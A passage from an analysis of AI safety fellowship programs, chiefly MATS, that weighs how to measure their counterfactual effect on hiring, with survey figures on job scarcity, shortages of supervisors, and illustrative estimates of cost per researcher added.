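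Kidd's objections to a lottery are good, but they don't apply to a comparison that uses old records. As Thomas-Walters replied, such a comparison wouldn't require randomizing anyone or giving a mentor a fellow they hadn't chosen. MATS already has application data for its sixth and seventh programs, which finished long enough ago for the 6 to 18 months to have passed. The waiting-list comparison would be the obvious place to start.

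Kidd has also pointed to Coefficient Giving's private studies of MATS, but outsiders can't tell whether those studies compared fellows with anyone else. He wrote that placements, citations and money raised are simple to count, but that it is "very hard to see the counterfactual here".

### Would someone else have got the job?

Following applicants shows what happened to them but not who would have filled the jobs otherwise, so programs would have to ask employers too. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. The only organization she found that comes close to this is 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organization to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

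How much a fellowship adds by placing someone also depends on how good the runner-up was. In a 2024 survey of organizations in and around effective altruism, not only in AI safety, respondents said how much they would pay to get their first choice instead of their second. One reader calculated from the answers that employers saw the first choice as about 23 to 46 percent more valuable, depending on the kind of role. So a fellowship that trains the candidate who gets the job may add something even when the runner-up was good. The runner-up may also find another job in the field, in which case someone else misses out.

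Some evidence suggests that AI safety jobs are scarcer than good candidates. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, complained that every new role on the 80,000 Hours job board seems to attract hundreds of applicants with top credentials. That is one person's impression, but some employers have had similar experiences. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead or recruit for organizations in it. It describes an organization that received 670 applications for a single special projects position, and a hiring manager who routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance immediately. With that many good applicants, it is hard to argue that a job would have gone to someone much worse if a fellow had not taken it.

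Interviewees also reported that positions stay open for months, and that some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. One organization found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials. If an employer would otherwise have left a job empty, a fellowship alumnus who fills it does add someone. However, these interviews mostly concern experienced people moving from other professions, while most fellowship alumni are looking for research jobs.

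For technical research, MATS concluded from its 23 interviews in late 2025 that the main shortage is of senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, so organizations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. Żurek's review of hiring needs reached a similar conclusion, and also found a shortage of experienced operations staff and grantmakers. The shortage of supervisors reduces the value of a typical junior placement. If an organization can supervise only two new researchers, it can't take a third just because another fellowship graduate applies, so hiring that graduate means turning someone else away. A graduate who needs less supervision than the other candidates adds more, because they take up less of a supervisor's time.

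Even if fellowships added no one to the field, they could still save employers time. A commenter on the audit made this point, and Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a real service. She thought programs could roughly measure it by asking hiring managers what it would have cost to find the same person. Employers told MATS that having worked with someone, or having a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust, is far more useful than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship provides this kind of evidence by letting a mentor watch someone work for three months. Some employers wanted four-week trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Others thought even three months was too short to tell who could work independently.

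Alumni's own answers suggest that help in competing for jobs is important. In the 2025 MATS survey, almost as many respondents mentioned a stronger résumé as increased skill, and many also mentioned a mentor's reference. A stronger résumé and a reference may help employers choose better, but they don't make someone a better researcher the way new skills do.

All this could make a large difference to the cost of adding someone to the field. At Kidd's cost per additional fellow, MATS spends about $54,400 per alumnus in safety work if 75 percent of alumni work in the field. If only 40 percent of those alumni needed MATS to get there, the cost per person added is $136,000. If half of their jobs would otherwise have gone to someone as good, that cost doubles to $272,000. The 40 percent and the half are invented, and the calculation leaves out the value of speeding careers up or helping employers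 choose.

Alumni who found organizations create jobs instead of competing for existing ones. If Hobbhahn is right that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS, neither would its jobs. Some of the people in those jobs never attended MATS, so they don't appear in its placement rate.
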